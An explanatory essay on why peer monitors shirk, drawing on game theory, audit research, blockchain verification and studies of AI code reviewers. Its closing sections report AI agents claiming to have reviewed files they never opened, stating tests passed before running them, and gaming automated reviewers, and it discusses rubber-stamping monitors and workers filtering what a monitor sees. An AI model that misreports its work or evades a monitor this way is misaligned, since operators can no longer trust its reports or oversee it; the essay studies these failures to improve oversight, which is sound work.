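# How peer monitoring fails when the monitors have reasons to shirk, among people and among AI systems

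## Peer monitoring, shirking and proxy measures

Peer monitoring is oversight by checkers who are of the same kind as those they check and who often do the same work. Programmers read one another's code before a company ships it, and scientists referee one another's papers. Software companies now also use one AI system to check another's work. All of this checking depends on effort that outsiders can rarely observe, so a checker can shirk without anyone noticing.

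Suppose an AI agent writes a change to a bank's payment software and accidentally deletes the line that stops customers from withdrawing more than they have. A second agent reviews the change. The operator who runs both agents sees only the verdict, "approved" or "rejected".

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. An agent is such a model running in a loop, with tools for opening files, running code or sending messages. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) describe each agent in their experiments by its model, the role a written prompt gives it, its tools, the other agents it can reach and its first tasks.

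The operator is the principal, the person or organisation that wants the work done properly but sees only reports of it. The writing agent is the worker, and the reviewing agent, which checks the work and reports a verdict, is the monitor. Since both are agents of the same kind, the operator relies on peer monitoring. One agent can also have both roles, as in one set-up that Srinivasan and colleagues tried, where eight coding agents reviewed one another's output.

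The case is simple but plausible. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact share deserves some caution. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that the AI company Anthropic's model Claude writes about 90% of the code for the company's own programming tool. A second agent reads each change before any colleague does. The change then goes through automated tests, a security review and, if it is riskier, human approval, so Anthropic's engineers have much more to rely on than the second agent's verdict.

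In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone, a definition the economist Leonid Hurwicz gives in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). Suppose the bank's reviewer earns the same credit for any verdict, the writer earns credit for each approval, and both would rather avoid the effort of being careful. Then a careless writer and a reviewer that approves everything unread are in equilibrium, even though the bank does badly. The writer gains nothing by taking more care, because its work is approved anyway, and the reviewer gains nothing by reading, because it earns the same credit either way.

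Hurwicz cautions that equilibrium analysis usually assumes players choose only among moves the rules permit. The bank's rules require the reviewer to read before approving or rejecting. Approving without reading breaks those rules, and preventing it takes an enforcer, which raises again the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who guards the guards.

### What shirking is, and what only looks like it

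Shirking means withholding effort one could have given while reporting as if one had given it. A reviewer that runs out of time and says so has not shirked. *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage*, by the political scientists Brehm and Gates, examines who influences whether American bureaucrats work, shirk or sabotage. Shirking and sabotage can be hard for a supervisor to tell apart from a distance.

Suppose the bank's reviewer approves the faulty change. If it shirked, it had the time and skill to read the file but never opened it, or stopped after twenty lines. Approving work without examining it is called rubber-stamping. Researchers have found AI agents reporting on files they never opened, though whether "shirking" is the right word for a machine needs a separate argument.

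A reviewer who reads every line could give the same approval because they do not know how the rest of the payment system uses this code, and so cannot see that the missing line matters. Human reviewers often lack this kind of context. In the survey that Kerner reports, only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far the effects of a change might reach.

A reviewer who passes faulty software may have seen the fault and chosen not to report it. In collusion, the monitor and the worker both gain from a false report, whether they agree on it openly or fall into a tacit habit of passing each other's work. A reviewer can commit sabotage alone, and one who wants the software to fail may work hard to make that happen.

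Honest bias is the least visible of these problems. The reviewer reads carefully and believes its verdict, but it leans towards approval, perhaps because the code looks like something it would have written. Rewarding effort, which might reform a shirker, would not correct this bias because the reviewer is already trying its best. More background information would help a reviewer that lacked context, but it would also help a saboteur.

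Inability and honest bias can be hard to tell apart in real cases. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) tested an OpenAI code reviewer on faults that people had already confirmed, and varied how much computation the reviewer could use for thinking. With less computation, the reviewer found fewer faults, and its performance fell faster on code written by OpenAI's own model than on human code. Writer and reviewer were the same underlying model. This was not shirking, since the experimenters set the limit. It could be inability, if faults in model-written code are subtler and take longer to find, or equally honest bias, if a quick review repeats the misjudgments the model made when writing the code. Both explanations predict these results, but giving the same code to a reviewer built on an unrelated model could help separate them. If that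 reviewer's performance fell just as steeply, the code itself would be the likelier cause.

### Goodhart's law

An operator who cannot observe effort will look for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the operator wants, such as the number of reviews completed in place of careful reviewing. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or systems are rewarded for it. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, made the narrower claim that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. The paper uses *G* for the true goal and *M* for the metric, and in its simplest case the operator keeps whatever scores above some threshold on *M*.

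In the **regressional** variant, the metric is the goal plus noise, so selecting high scorers also selects for luck. An operator who keeps the reviewers with the best marks on a short test will keep some that guessed well. Suppose true skill and test error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10, and that skill averages 50 and error averages zero. Reviewers who score 80 then have an average skill of 65, because on average half of their 30-point lead over the mean is luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the amount by which to discount a high score.

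The **extremal** variant appears when selection pushes the metric into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Reviewers who leave five comments on a change may be more careful than those who leave two, but a reviewer that leaves three hundred is probably raising trivial points, such as comma placement. A simple discount on the metric does not correct for this, because data from ordinary reviewers do not show that the relationship will break down.

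In the **causal** variant, the principal's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the quality it stands for. An operator notices that careful reviewers write long reports, changes the template so that all reports are long, and can no longer use length to identify careful reviewers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies the effects of optimising a language model against an automatic scorer, gives a similar hypothetical example. If informative answers tend to be long, the scorer may start giving longer answers higher scores, and optimisation then makes the answers longer without improving them.

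The **adversarial** variant needs a second party with its own aims. For example, a reviewer that earns credit for each completed review might approve changes without reading them, so the number of completed reviews rises even though the changes go unchecked. Manheim and Garrabrant also place the "cobra effect" here. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. A bounty on bugs could similarly tempt a writer and a reviewer to create bugs and collect the reward.

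The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful and that the regressional variant hardly seems to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force for monitoring, because a reviewer that responds to the metric can also respond to the operator's corrections, while noise in a test stays the same. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial effects aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to produce them. By April 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its coding agent for attempts to game an automated reviewer.

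The harm a bad metric does depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a simple model in which the metric equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, the law is very weak, and optimizing the metric mostly yields a smaller gain than the metric indicates. If very large discrepancies are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, then among the top scorers a higher score goes with a *worse* result. A count of completed reviews could easily have such large discrepancies. For most reviewers the count misstates the care taken by a little, but an agent that approves everything unread can finish thousands of reviews in a day and will rank first.

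### Several parties, each with its own metric

The cases so far involve one party optimising one metric. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that several optimising parties can produce failures that none of them would produce alone. In one of his models, each agent *i* raises a quantity *x<sub>i</sub>*, which is also its own metric. The shared goal is *a* + Σ*x<sub>i</sub>* when the total Σ*x<sub>i</sub>* is at or below a threshold *T*, and *a* − Σ*x<sub>i</sub>* when it is above *T*. No agent sees the others' quantities.

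Suppose this model has five reviewers, *x<sub>i</sub>* is the number of changes each one approves per hour, and *T* is 50, the number that later tests and repair staff can handle. If each reviewer approves ten changes, the goal is *a* + 50. If each approves eleven, all five metrics improve by 10%, but the goal falls to *a* − 55. No reviewer has lied, and an audit of any one of them would find only a slight increase in speed.

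Manheim calls this accidental steering. He also lists coordination failure, adversarial optimisation, spoofing or filtering another agent's inputs, and taking over another agent's goal. Of these, a worker could most easily use filtering on its monitor, by showing it only the harmless part of a change. These are toy models. Manheim's real-world parallel for the threshold case is fishing, where each fleet sees its own waters while the whole stock nears collapse.

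### Two proxies, one resting on the other

Peer oversight relies on two proxies. The operator does not read the code, so they use the monitor's verdict to judge the quality of the work. They do not watch the review either, so they use some measure of the monitor to judge the quality of the checking. Either proxy can look good when the thing it stands for is bad. When both fail this way, the result is a false all-clear, which is a report that everything was checked and is in order when part of the work was never opened and contains a fault.

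Accountants have worked on the second proxy for decades. In 1981 Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, describes this as one of the two most cited definitions. The joint probability is P(discover) × P(report | discover), so an auditor who finds 80% of breaches and reports half of those scores 0.4, as does one who finds 40% and reports them all. By counting reported breaches, a client's shareholders could not tell whether their auditor lacked candour, like the first, or diligence or skill, like the second.

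Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, note that there is little agreement on what audit quality means. They judge its present level in the United States to be historically high, based on how often companies have to make material corrections to published accounts. But corrections can be rare either because auditors are good or because their clients report honestly. The accounting researcher Aobdia points out that output measures in general mix the quality of the company's own reporting with the quality of the audit. He prefers the findings of the American audit regulator, whose inspectors, all experienced former auditors, look at whether the audit team did its job. Unlike peer monitors, these inspectors are outsiders who do not share the rewards of the people they check.

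The same ambiguity arises in software. Wang reports that between June and September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that engineers had to undo fell by more than 40%. Either better review or better-written code would explain the drop.

Approval rates are even more ambiguous. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that approves or denies requests by OpenAI's coding agent to act outside its restricted workspace. It approved 99.1% of real requests, and few operators would notice the difference between that and a reviewer that approved everything without checking. In a separate test, the agent correctly denied 90.3% of constructed cases of overeager behaviour, which shows that it does examine requests. That test was possible because its designers had the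 ground truth (the correct verdict on each case, known independently of any monitor's report), which is seldom available in everyday work.

Operators who can't measure a monitor's performance directly rely on indirect evidence. Trębacz and colleagues concede that there is "no clean direct measurement" of whether OpenAI's reviewer keeps a real advantage over the model whose code it checks, so they use practical proxies. They also report that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That figure is decent evidence about the comments, but it leaves out any faults the reviewer didn't mention. Many organisations have less evidence than this. In the survey Kerner reports, 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach users, and 24% said their organisations track no review metrics at all.

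The bank's operator is in much the same position. The word "approved" doesn't show whether the reviewer looked at the change or reported what it saw, and perhaps no one other than the reviewer can tell.

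## Why a monitor skips checks that cost it something

Suppose the bank's operator stops giving the reviewer the same credit for every verdict. Instead, each time the reviewer catches careless work, it earns a bonus and the writer loses credit. In the inspection game, a standard model of this situation, increasing the writer's penalty makes the reviewer read less and leaves the writer just as careless as before.

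### The inspection game

The worker either does a job properly or shirks, and the monitor decides whether to inspect without knowing which. The worker gains *g* by shirking if the monitor does not inspect, and loses *P* if it does. The monitor loses *c* whenever it inspects but earns a reward *R* if the worker shirked, because an inspection always uncovers shirking. In this game *R* is larger than *c*, since otherwise the monitor would never gain by inspecting.

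| | Monitor inspects | Monitor does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Worker shirks | worker −*P*, monitor *R* − *c* | worker *g*, monitor 0 |
| Worker does the job | worker 0, monitor −*c* | worker 0, monitor 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the worker always shirks, the monitor should inspect every job, but then the worker should stop shirking. Once the worker stops, the monitor has nothing to find and saves *c* by not inspecting, so the worker can safely shirk again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which the worker shirks with some probability and the monitor inspects with some probability.

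The monitor's payoffs determine how often the worker shirks. If the worker shirks with probability *s*, an inspection earns the monitor *sR* − *c* on average, and skipping it earns nothing. The monitor will inspect every job if *sR* exceeds *c* and none if *sR* is less than *c*, so it inspects some jobs and skips others only when *s* = *c*/*R*. Similarly, the worker's payoffs determine how often the monitor inspects. If the monitor inspects with probability *q*, shirking earns the worker (1 − *q*)*g* − *qP* on average, which is zero when *q* = *g*/(*g* + *P*).

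With *g* = 2, *P* = 8, *c* = 1 and *R* = 10, the worker shirks on 10% of jobs and the monitor inspects 20% of them. The monitor misses 80% of the shirking, so the worker shirks undetected on 8% of all jobs.

Now the operator raises the penalty to 18. If the monitor kept inspecting one job in five, shirking would lose the worker 2 points on average (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 18), so the worker would stop. But the monitor would then be losing points on inspections that found nothing, so it would inspect less. The two sides balance again only when the monitor inspects 10% of jobs, the rate at which the worker breaks even by shirking, and the worker shirks on 10%, the rate at which the monitor breaks even by inspecting. The worker shirks as often as before, but the monitor inspects half as often, so undetected shirking rises from 8% to 9% of jobs.

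The penalty paradox is that changing the penalty for shirking changes how often the monitor inspects, but not how often the worker shirks. The worker's rate of shirking has to leave the monitor with nothing to gain by inspecting more or less, so it depends only on what the monitor gains and loses by inspecting. The penalty affects only the worker's payoffs. An operator who wants less shirking therefore has to change the monitor's payoffs.

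| Change to the example | Shirking | Inspection | Undetected shirking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Penalty raised from 8 to 18 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Reward for a catch doubled to 20 | 5% | 20% | 4% |
| Cost of inspecting halved to 0.5 | 5% | 20% | 4% |

Paradoxically, doubling the reward does not make the monitor inspect more often. No penalty on the worker can improve the bank's original arrangement, in which *R* is zero.

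### Laboratory tests

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested whether real people behave like this by having 196 participants at the University of Leipzig play a version of the game for money. Players first earned points in a quiz. Half then became potential thieves and half inspectors for 30 rounds. Each round randomly grouped two potential thieves with two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to check one of the potential thieves and received 10 for catching a theft.

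The fine was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. The first experiment began with the low fine and the second with the high one. Thieves kept what they took even when caught, so the fine corresponds to *g* + *P* in the example above. In equilibrium, theft should stay at 50% while inspection drops from 83% under the low fine to 20% under the high one. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds.

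| | Predicted | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low fine | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high fine | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, low fine | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high fine | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The inspectors did look less often when the fine was high, as the theory predicts, but the drop was much smaller than predicted. Theft also fell, although the theory predicts no change. In *Crime and Punishment*, a set of slides on the same experiment, Rauhut (2006) estimated that the higher fine cut theft by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15, rather than the predicted 63.

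An operator who cares about undetected faults has only limited reason to welcome the heavier fine. It reduced theft substantially, but inspectors also checked less often, which cancelled much of the benefit. Using the midpoint of each range, thefts that no inspector saw fell only from about 28% of decisions to about 25% in both experiments.

Rauhut and Junker also simulated the game with software agents that did not know their opponents' payoffs and remembered only how often they had encountered a theft or an inspection. When these agents responded exactly to that experience, their average rates settled near the equilibrium, so the paradox does not depend on anyone reasoning about an opponent. When random noise made up about half of each decision, the rates resembled those of the human players. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people *because* they calculate imperfectly.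 This is plausible, though they chose the amount of noise to fit the data. If they are right, monitors that follow their rewards more closely than students do should behave more as the paradox predicts.

The prediction about rewards has also been only partly confirmed. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015), 200 people played an inspection game with larger or smaller rewards for inspectors. Larger rewards reduced theft, as predicted, but they also increased inspection, which in theory should have stayed the same. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) reports that people learn only slowly in inspection games, which may partly explain why their own payoffs influence them more than the theory predicts.

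The effect of a fine also depends on who receives it. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) starts from a model in which the inspecting authority collects the fines and pays the bonuses for good conduct itself. A fine then gives the authority more to gain from catching misconduct, while a bonus makes it more expensive to inspect someone who is behaving well. The theory therefore predicts that fines deter misconduct and bonuses encourage it. In the experiment, fines did deter misconduct. This does not contradict the penalty paradox, which concerns penalties that bring the monitor nothing.

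In another experiment, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues let employers decide on sanctions or rewards after seeing how a round had turned out. Sanctions and rewards reduced shirking equally well when employers could use them only after an inspection, but rewards worked better when employers could use them without inspecting.

Heavy penalties can also fail later, when someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to punish. Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, found that laboratory participants acting as judges punished suspects less often when fines were high and the evidence was unclear. The judges were far more worried about punishing the innocent than about letting the guilty go. The inspection game leaves this out because it assumes that every inspection is conclusive.

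### The verifier's dilemma

Computers run for profit play a version of the same game. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly as a chain of blocks, each holding a batch of transactions. On Bitcoin, and on Ethereum until 2022, computers called miners race to add the next block by solving a puzzle, and the winner earns a reward. Every miner is also supposed to check the blocks its rivals add, but this peer monitoring is unpaid.

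*How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena and colleagues, 2016) credits the name "verifier's dilemma" to a 2015 paper by Luu, Teutsch, Kulkarni and Saxena. A miner that stops to check a long computation falls behind in the race for the next block, but one that skips the check may build on an invalid block and lose its reward when others reject the result. Which choice pays better depends on how many others are checking, which a miner cannot see. If enough miners skip the check, the network can agree on an incorrect ledger.

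The link with the inspection game is clearest where one party does the computing and others may challenge it. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for running AI models. A submitter runs the model and posts the answer and a deposit *S*. Validators can rerun the model and challenge the answer during a set period, and if nobody does, the answer stands. Running the model costs either side *C*. If a submitter cheats unnoticed, the submitter gains *B* and the validators lose *L*. If a validator exposes the cheating, the validator earns *R* and the submitter loses *S*.

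In equilibrium, the submitter cheats with probability *C*/(*R* + *L*), and the validator checks with probability (*B* + *C*)/(*B* + *S*). (The second formula follows the proof because the printed theorem has an error in the denominator.) As before, the rate of cheating depends only on the validator's payoffs. With *C* = 1, *B* = 1, *S* = 9, *R* = 8 and *L* = 2, the submitter cheats 10% of the time and the validator checks 20% of the time, as in the bank example. Raising the deposit *S* to 19 halves the rate of checking but doesn't change the rate of cheating. The only new term is *L*, the validator's loss from bad answers, which gives it a reason to check beyond the reward and so lowers the rate of cheating.

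The temptation to skip a check grows with the time the check takes. Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, timed about 324,000 Ethereum transactions on an ordinary desktop computer and used the results to simulate mining. At the block size then in use, checking a full block took 0.23 seconds on average, while a new block appeared about every 12 seconds. A miner that skipped all checks increased its earnings by less than 2%. With blocks sixteen times as large, a check took 3.18 seconds, and a skipping miner with a tenth of the network's computing power earned about 22% more than its share.

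These figures assume that every block is valid and full of programs to run, so they are close to a worst case. Small miners gained the most from skipping, because a miner does not have to check its own blocks. A miner with 40% of the computing power had only the other 60% of blocks to check, and gained about 14% by skipping them. Alharby and colleagues also found that the problem gets worse as invalid blocks become rarer, and they suggest that designers might insert some on purpose.

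Some Bitcoin miners were already skipping checks by 2015. A new rule about the format of signatures was due to take effect once miners had signalled support for it in 950 of the last 1,000 blocks, and they reached that threshold early on 4 July. Soon afterwards, a small miner that had not upgraded produced a block that broke the rule. Miners that had signalled support should have rejected it, but miners with about half of the network's computing power were building on new blocks without fully checking them.

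Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks* lists six invalid blocks in a row. The miner BTC Nuggets made the first, F2Pool made four of the next five, and AntPool made the other. None of these five contained ordinary transactions, as one would expect from miners that had not read the previous block and so could not tell which payments it already included. A second run of three invalid blocks followed the next day. The miners lost more than $50,000 in income, and users of some wallets had to wait for 30 more blocks than usual before trusting a payment.

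*Fork of invalid blocks due to BIP66 violations* (Todd, 2015), a message sent to other Bitcoin developers while the first run of invalid blocks was still growing, explained why miners built on blocks they had not checked. A miner often receives the short summary of a new block a few seconds, or a few tens of seconds, before it can receive and check the whole block. Starting on the next block immediately brings in a little more revenue, which matters because mining's profit margins are thin. Todd added that any invalid block, whatever its cause, would have set off the same failure.

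The miner broke the rule by accident. In the inspection game, the worker shirks more when the monitor inspects less, which keeps some inspection worthwhile. Accidents don't become more frequent when inspection drops. Suppose the bank's writer never shirks but makes honest mistakes in 4% of its changes. With the same payoffs as before, each inspection gives the reviewer an expected payoff of 0.04 × 10 − 1 = −0.6, so a reviewer that only maximizes its payoff inspects nothing and every mistake gets through. A monitor can therefore end up checking a careful, honest worker's output less than a cheat's.

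### Committing to an inspection rate

The paradox depends on the monitor being free to inspect less once inspections are no longer worthwhile. A monitor that could commit to an inspection rate in advance would avoid it. Suppose the bank's reviewer commits to reading 21% of changes, chosen at random, and the writer believes it. Shirking then loses the writer 0.1 points on average (0.79 × 2 − 0.21 × 8), so the writer stops. If the penalty rises from 8 to 18, reading 11% is enough. With commitment, a heavier penalty therefore allows the same deterrence with about half the inspections.

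This objection is right in theory, but the commitment is hard to keep. If the writer never shirks, the reviewer spends effort inspecting 21 of every hundred changes and catches nothing, so each day it would do better to skip the inspections and claim it had done them. Someone else has to compensate the reviewer for inspecting, whatever it finds, and make sure that the inspections happen, but the operator sees only the reports.

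*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority in this position. The authority hires a monitor and can count the offenders caught, but it cannot see how hard the monitor looks or how much misconduct there is. Different inspection rates can produce the same count. If 50% of workers shirk when the monitor inspects 10% of jobs, and 10% shirk when it inspects 50%, both rates produce five catches per hundred jobs. A monitor paid by the count will choose the lower rate, because it takes less work. The paper proves that when several levels of effort produce the same outcome, the authority can get only the lowest of them. It also finds that even though the authority sets the terms, raising the expected punishment can reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum effort the authority can get from the monitor.

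Software can carry out part of such a commitment. An operator can program a random draw that sends 21% of changes to the reviewer, and nobody can quietly lower the rate. But the reviewer can still approve those changes without reading them.

The choice of what to check does need to be random. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) discusses an earlier scheme for checking that someone had really trained an AI model as claimed. Verifiers in that scheme checked the steps where the model had changed most, since those seemed the most suspicious, and attackers learned to forge training records that passed. In the paper's proposed scheme, the trainer has to use prescribed random seeds, so that an honest rerun gives the same result, and the verifier reruns a few stages picked at random. The longer the training, the smaller the share of the work the verifier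 has to repeat. Checking therefore takes much less computation, but the scheme still needs a separate mechanism to stop verifiers from being lazy when nobody cheats.

A principal can also demand proof that the monitor did the work. Conway and colleagues adapt the attention challenge for this. The submitter at first keeps the answer hidden. Each validator runs the model and combines its own answer with its network address, using a function whose output nobody can predict. If the result falls below a threshold, the validator must respond or pay a penalty. A validator that never ran the model cannot know whether it has to respond. If the chance of having to respond, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the cost of running the model, then checking is cheaper than skipping the check, even when nobody cheats.

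In their example, running the model costs a tenth of a cent, the validator has to respond one time in a thousand, and the penalty needs to be a little over a dollar. The challenge adds about a fifth of a cent per request, twice the cost of the computation it protects. The challenge also requires a task with one exact answer that is hard to guess. Code review doesn't qualify, because a reviewer that always answers "approved" will usually be right without reading anything.

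### People who do not cheat when nobody is looking

Many people do their jobs properly whether or not anyone checks. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, tested this in a call centre by varying how closely the employer monitored its staff. Economists often assume that employees are "rational cheaters", who shirk whenever the gain is greater than the expected cost. A significant fraction of the staff behaved that way, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the changes in monitoring.

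The difference between the two groups was related to how employees felt the employer treated them in general. The experiment varied the monitoring and not the treatment, so we can't conclude from it that good treatment makes people honest. Honest people could be more likely to feel well treated, or something else, such as temperament, could affect both.

*Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) sets out economists' standard reply that virtuous people exist, but an organisation has to design its rules with the others in mind. Rasmusen adds that honesty can have a place in rational models, and that rules designed for people indifferent to the truth have drawbacks that simpler rules for honest people would avoid.

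Adding honest workers to the inspection game lowers total shirking only when they make up more than 90% of the workforce. Suppose half of the bank's writers never shirk and the reviewer cannot tell which ones. The reviewer still inspects only if shirking reaches 10% overall, so in equilibrium the other half shirk on 20% of their jobs and the total stays at 10%. Once more than 90% of the writers are honest, the reviewer stops inspecting altogether and the rest shirk every time. If 95% are honest, 5% of jobs contain shirking and nobody detects it.

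Honest monitors have a much larger effect. A worker stops shirking once the chance of inspection passes 20%, so giving a quarter of reviews to monitors who read carefully regardless of pay is enough, provided the worker cannot tell which reviews those are. With the heavier penalty, a little over a tenth is enough. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* reaches a related result. When monitors have a strong personal wish to stop misconduct, the authority can obtain only high levels of monitoring, instead of only low ones.

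The Leipzig inspectors behaved a little like such monitors. Under the high fine, inspecting 20% of the time would have made theft break even, but they inspected 31% to 56% of the time. At those rates, a thief who cared only about money should have stopped stealing. Theft fell, but the players still stole in a third to a half of their decisions.

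## When an AI monitor can be said to shirk

The inspectors in Leipzig gave up points for every check they made. An AI reviewer earns no wage and loses no free time by reading one more file, so it can shirk only if reading has some other disadvantage for it.

### What effort means for a system without a wage

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Opening a file adds its tokens to the context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once, and reasoning about the file adds more. This uses the operator's time and money. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the tool's "effort" setting as letting users choose between more thinking and shorter waits, with less chance of reaching usage limits if they choose less thinking.

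In economists' models of hidden effort, someone must bear the burden of the effort. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) treats the token budget as effort. The agent picks this budget and a model, and the principal observes neither choice. In the game in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), each query for information lowers the payoff of the agent that makes it and mainly helps the next agent in the team.

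The bank's reviewer still has dispositions from training, though it has no such score to protect. Training makes outputs that scored well more likely. If long answers lost points during training, the finished model will tend to give short ones even though nobody deducts points any more. Effort deters a model in this sense if the model checks less when each check takes more tokens or steps. Experiments can test that without settling whether a model minds the work.

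The developer's choice of training rewards therefore determines, perhaps unintentionally, how much a check counts against the monitor. In the inspection game, a bigger reward for each catch reduced shirking, but promising the bank's AI reviewer a bonus would help only if training had made the model respond to bonuses.

### The argument and its premises

The case for saying that AI monitors shirk runs as follows:

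1. Checking uses tokens, time and context.
2. Training or instructions make the model economise on these.
3. The principal does not see how much checking the model did.
4. So the model reports more than it checked.

The conclusion also requires a reason for the model to misreport its work, because a model that saves effort when unobserved could open only four files and say so. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) suggest that training may supply that reason. If graders cannot tell finished work from a claim of finished work, admitting a gap may score worse than claiming completeness. Long tasks take more effort to finish, but claiming to have finished them still takes little. They did not test this explanation, though they note that OpenAI blamed similar false claims by its model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that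 looked successful.

An AI model can use more resources without doing more checking. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, raised the reasoning effort of six models, which multiplied the cost by up to 4.8. At the higher setting, Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote more tokens but used fewer tools, read less of the team's workspace, and missed problems it was supposed to notice.

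Developers train models to be brief. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes length penalties, which deduct reward for long outputs, as a primary strategy for making reasoning more efficient. Some methods target checking itself. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) penalises passages in which a model reconsiders its own work, and adjusts the penalty to the difficulty of the problem. In an example from *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), a model verified its answer seven more times after first reaching it. One version of the training cut this to three, and another to none. Those seven checks were unnecessary because the answer was right, but a monitor's first plausible verdict may be wrong, and a habit of stopping there could make it skip the check that would have revealed the error.

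*REA-RL* (2025) tries to prevent this side effect. It penalises answers that contain unusually few reflective words, such as "wait", "check" and "but", so that its length reward doesn't favour short answers without reflection. Goodhart's law applies here too, since a model can write "check" without checking anything.

Instructions can also make a model do less. Claude Opus 4.6 already set its own amount of reasoning for each task (Fortune, 2026). In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, and in April it also told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the 25-word instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop. Anthropic reversed both changes.

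Even the style of earlier text can affect how much a model checks its work. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) replaced a model's earlier reasoning with a compact version and let the model continue from the same program and test results. Extended verification appeared in 61.1% of a DeepSeek model's successful runs with the original reasoning, and in none with the compact version. All of these runs succeeded, so the missing verification did no visible harm in them.

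Many agents, however, make no attempt to save effort. *Termination Lag* (2026) finds that coding agents solve their tasks early and then keep working. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents kept querying a source after judging its results useless. When their budget was doubled, small models that had been told their budget made roughly twice as many calls to the failing source and gained nothing. Length penalties need not reduce accuracy either. *DLER* (2025) attributes earlier losses in accuracy to poor optimisation methods. So training can make a model check less to save effort, but an operator cannot assume that it has done so in any particular model.

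Yang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action an agent takes, so its report becomes the main account of the work. The agent's software usually keeps a record of those actions, which the operator could check but mostly doesn't.

### Claims of checks that never happened

Smyth and colleagues tested the conclusion directly with OverclaimBench, in which agents review collections of 100 to 519 files and report how they scoped the review. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs across twelve models, the agent left at least one file unopened. In these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have completed the review 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the gap 27.5% of the time and admitted it 19.6% of the time. In one run, Claude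 Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 mathematical proofs and reported reading all of them in full.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. The rates are weak evidence about ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose large, demanding collections after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably.

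In reports from real coding sessions, Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 cases. Perhaps few such claims concern skipped checks. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, while only 3.8% misdescribed the agent's actions and 6.2% misdescribed the outcome of a check. One agent did run a check, but it tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real service. It then reported that the plugin should start normally, and the plugin hung on the user's next try.

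When a check takes a single command, agents seem to carry it out. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), two coding agents ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps with readable tool records. In five of the 40 runs that *Truthgate* (2026) describes, the agent wrote a report saying the tests passed before it had run them. The tests failed, and the agent corrected its report in all five runs.

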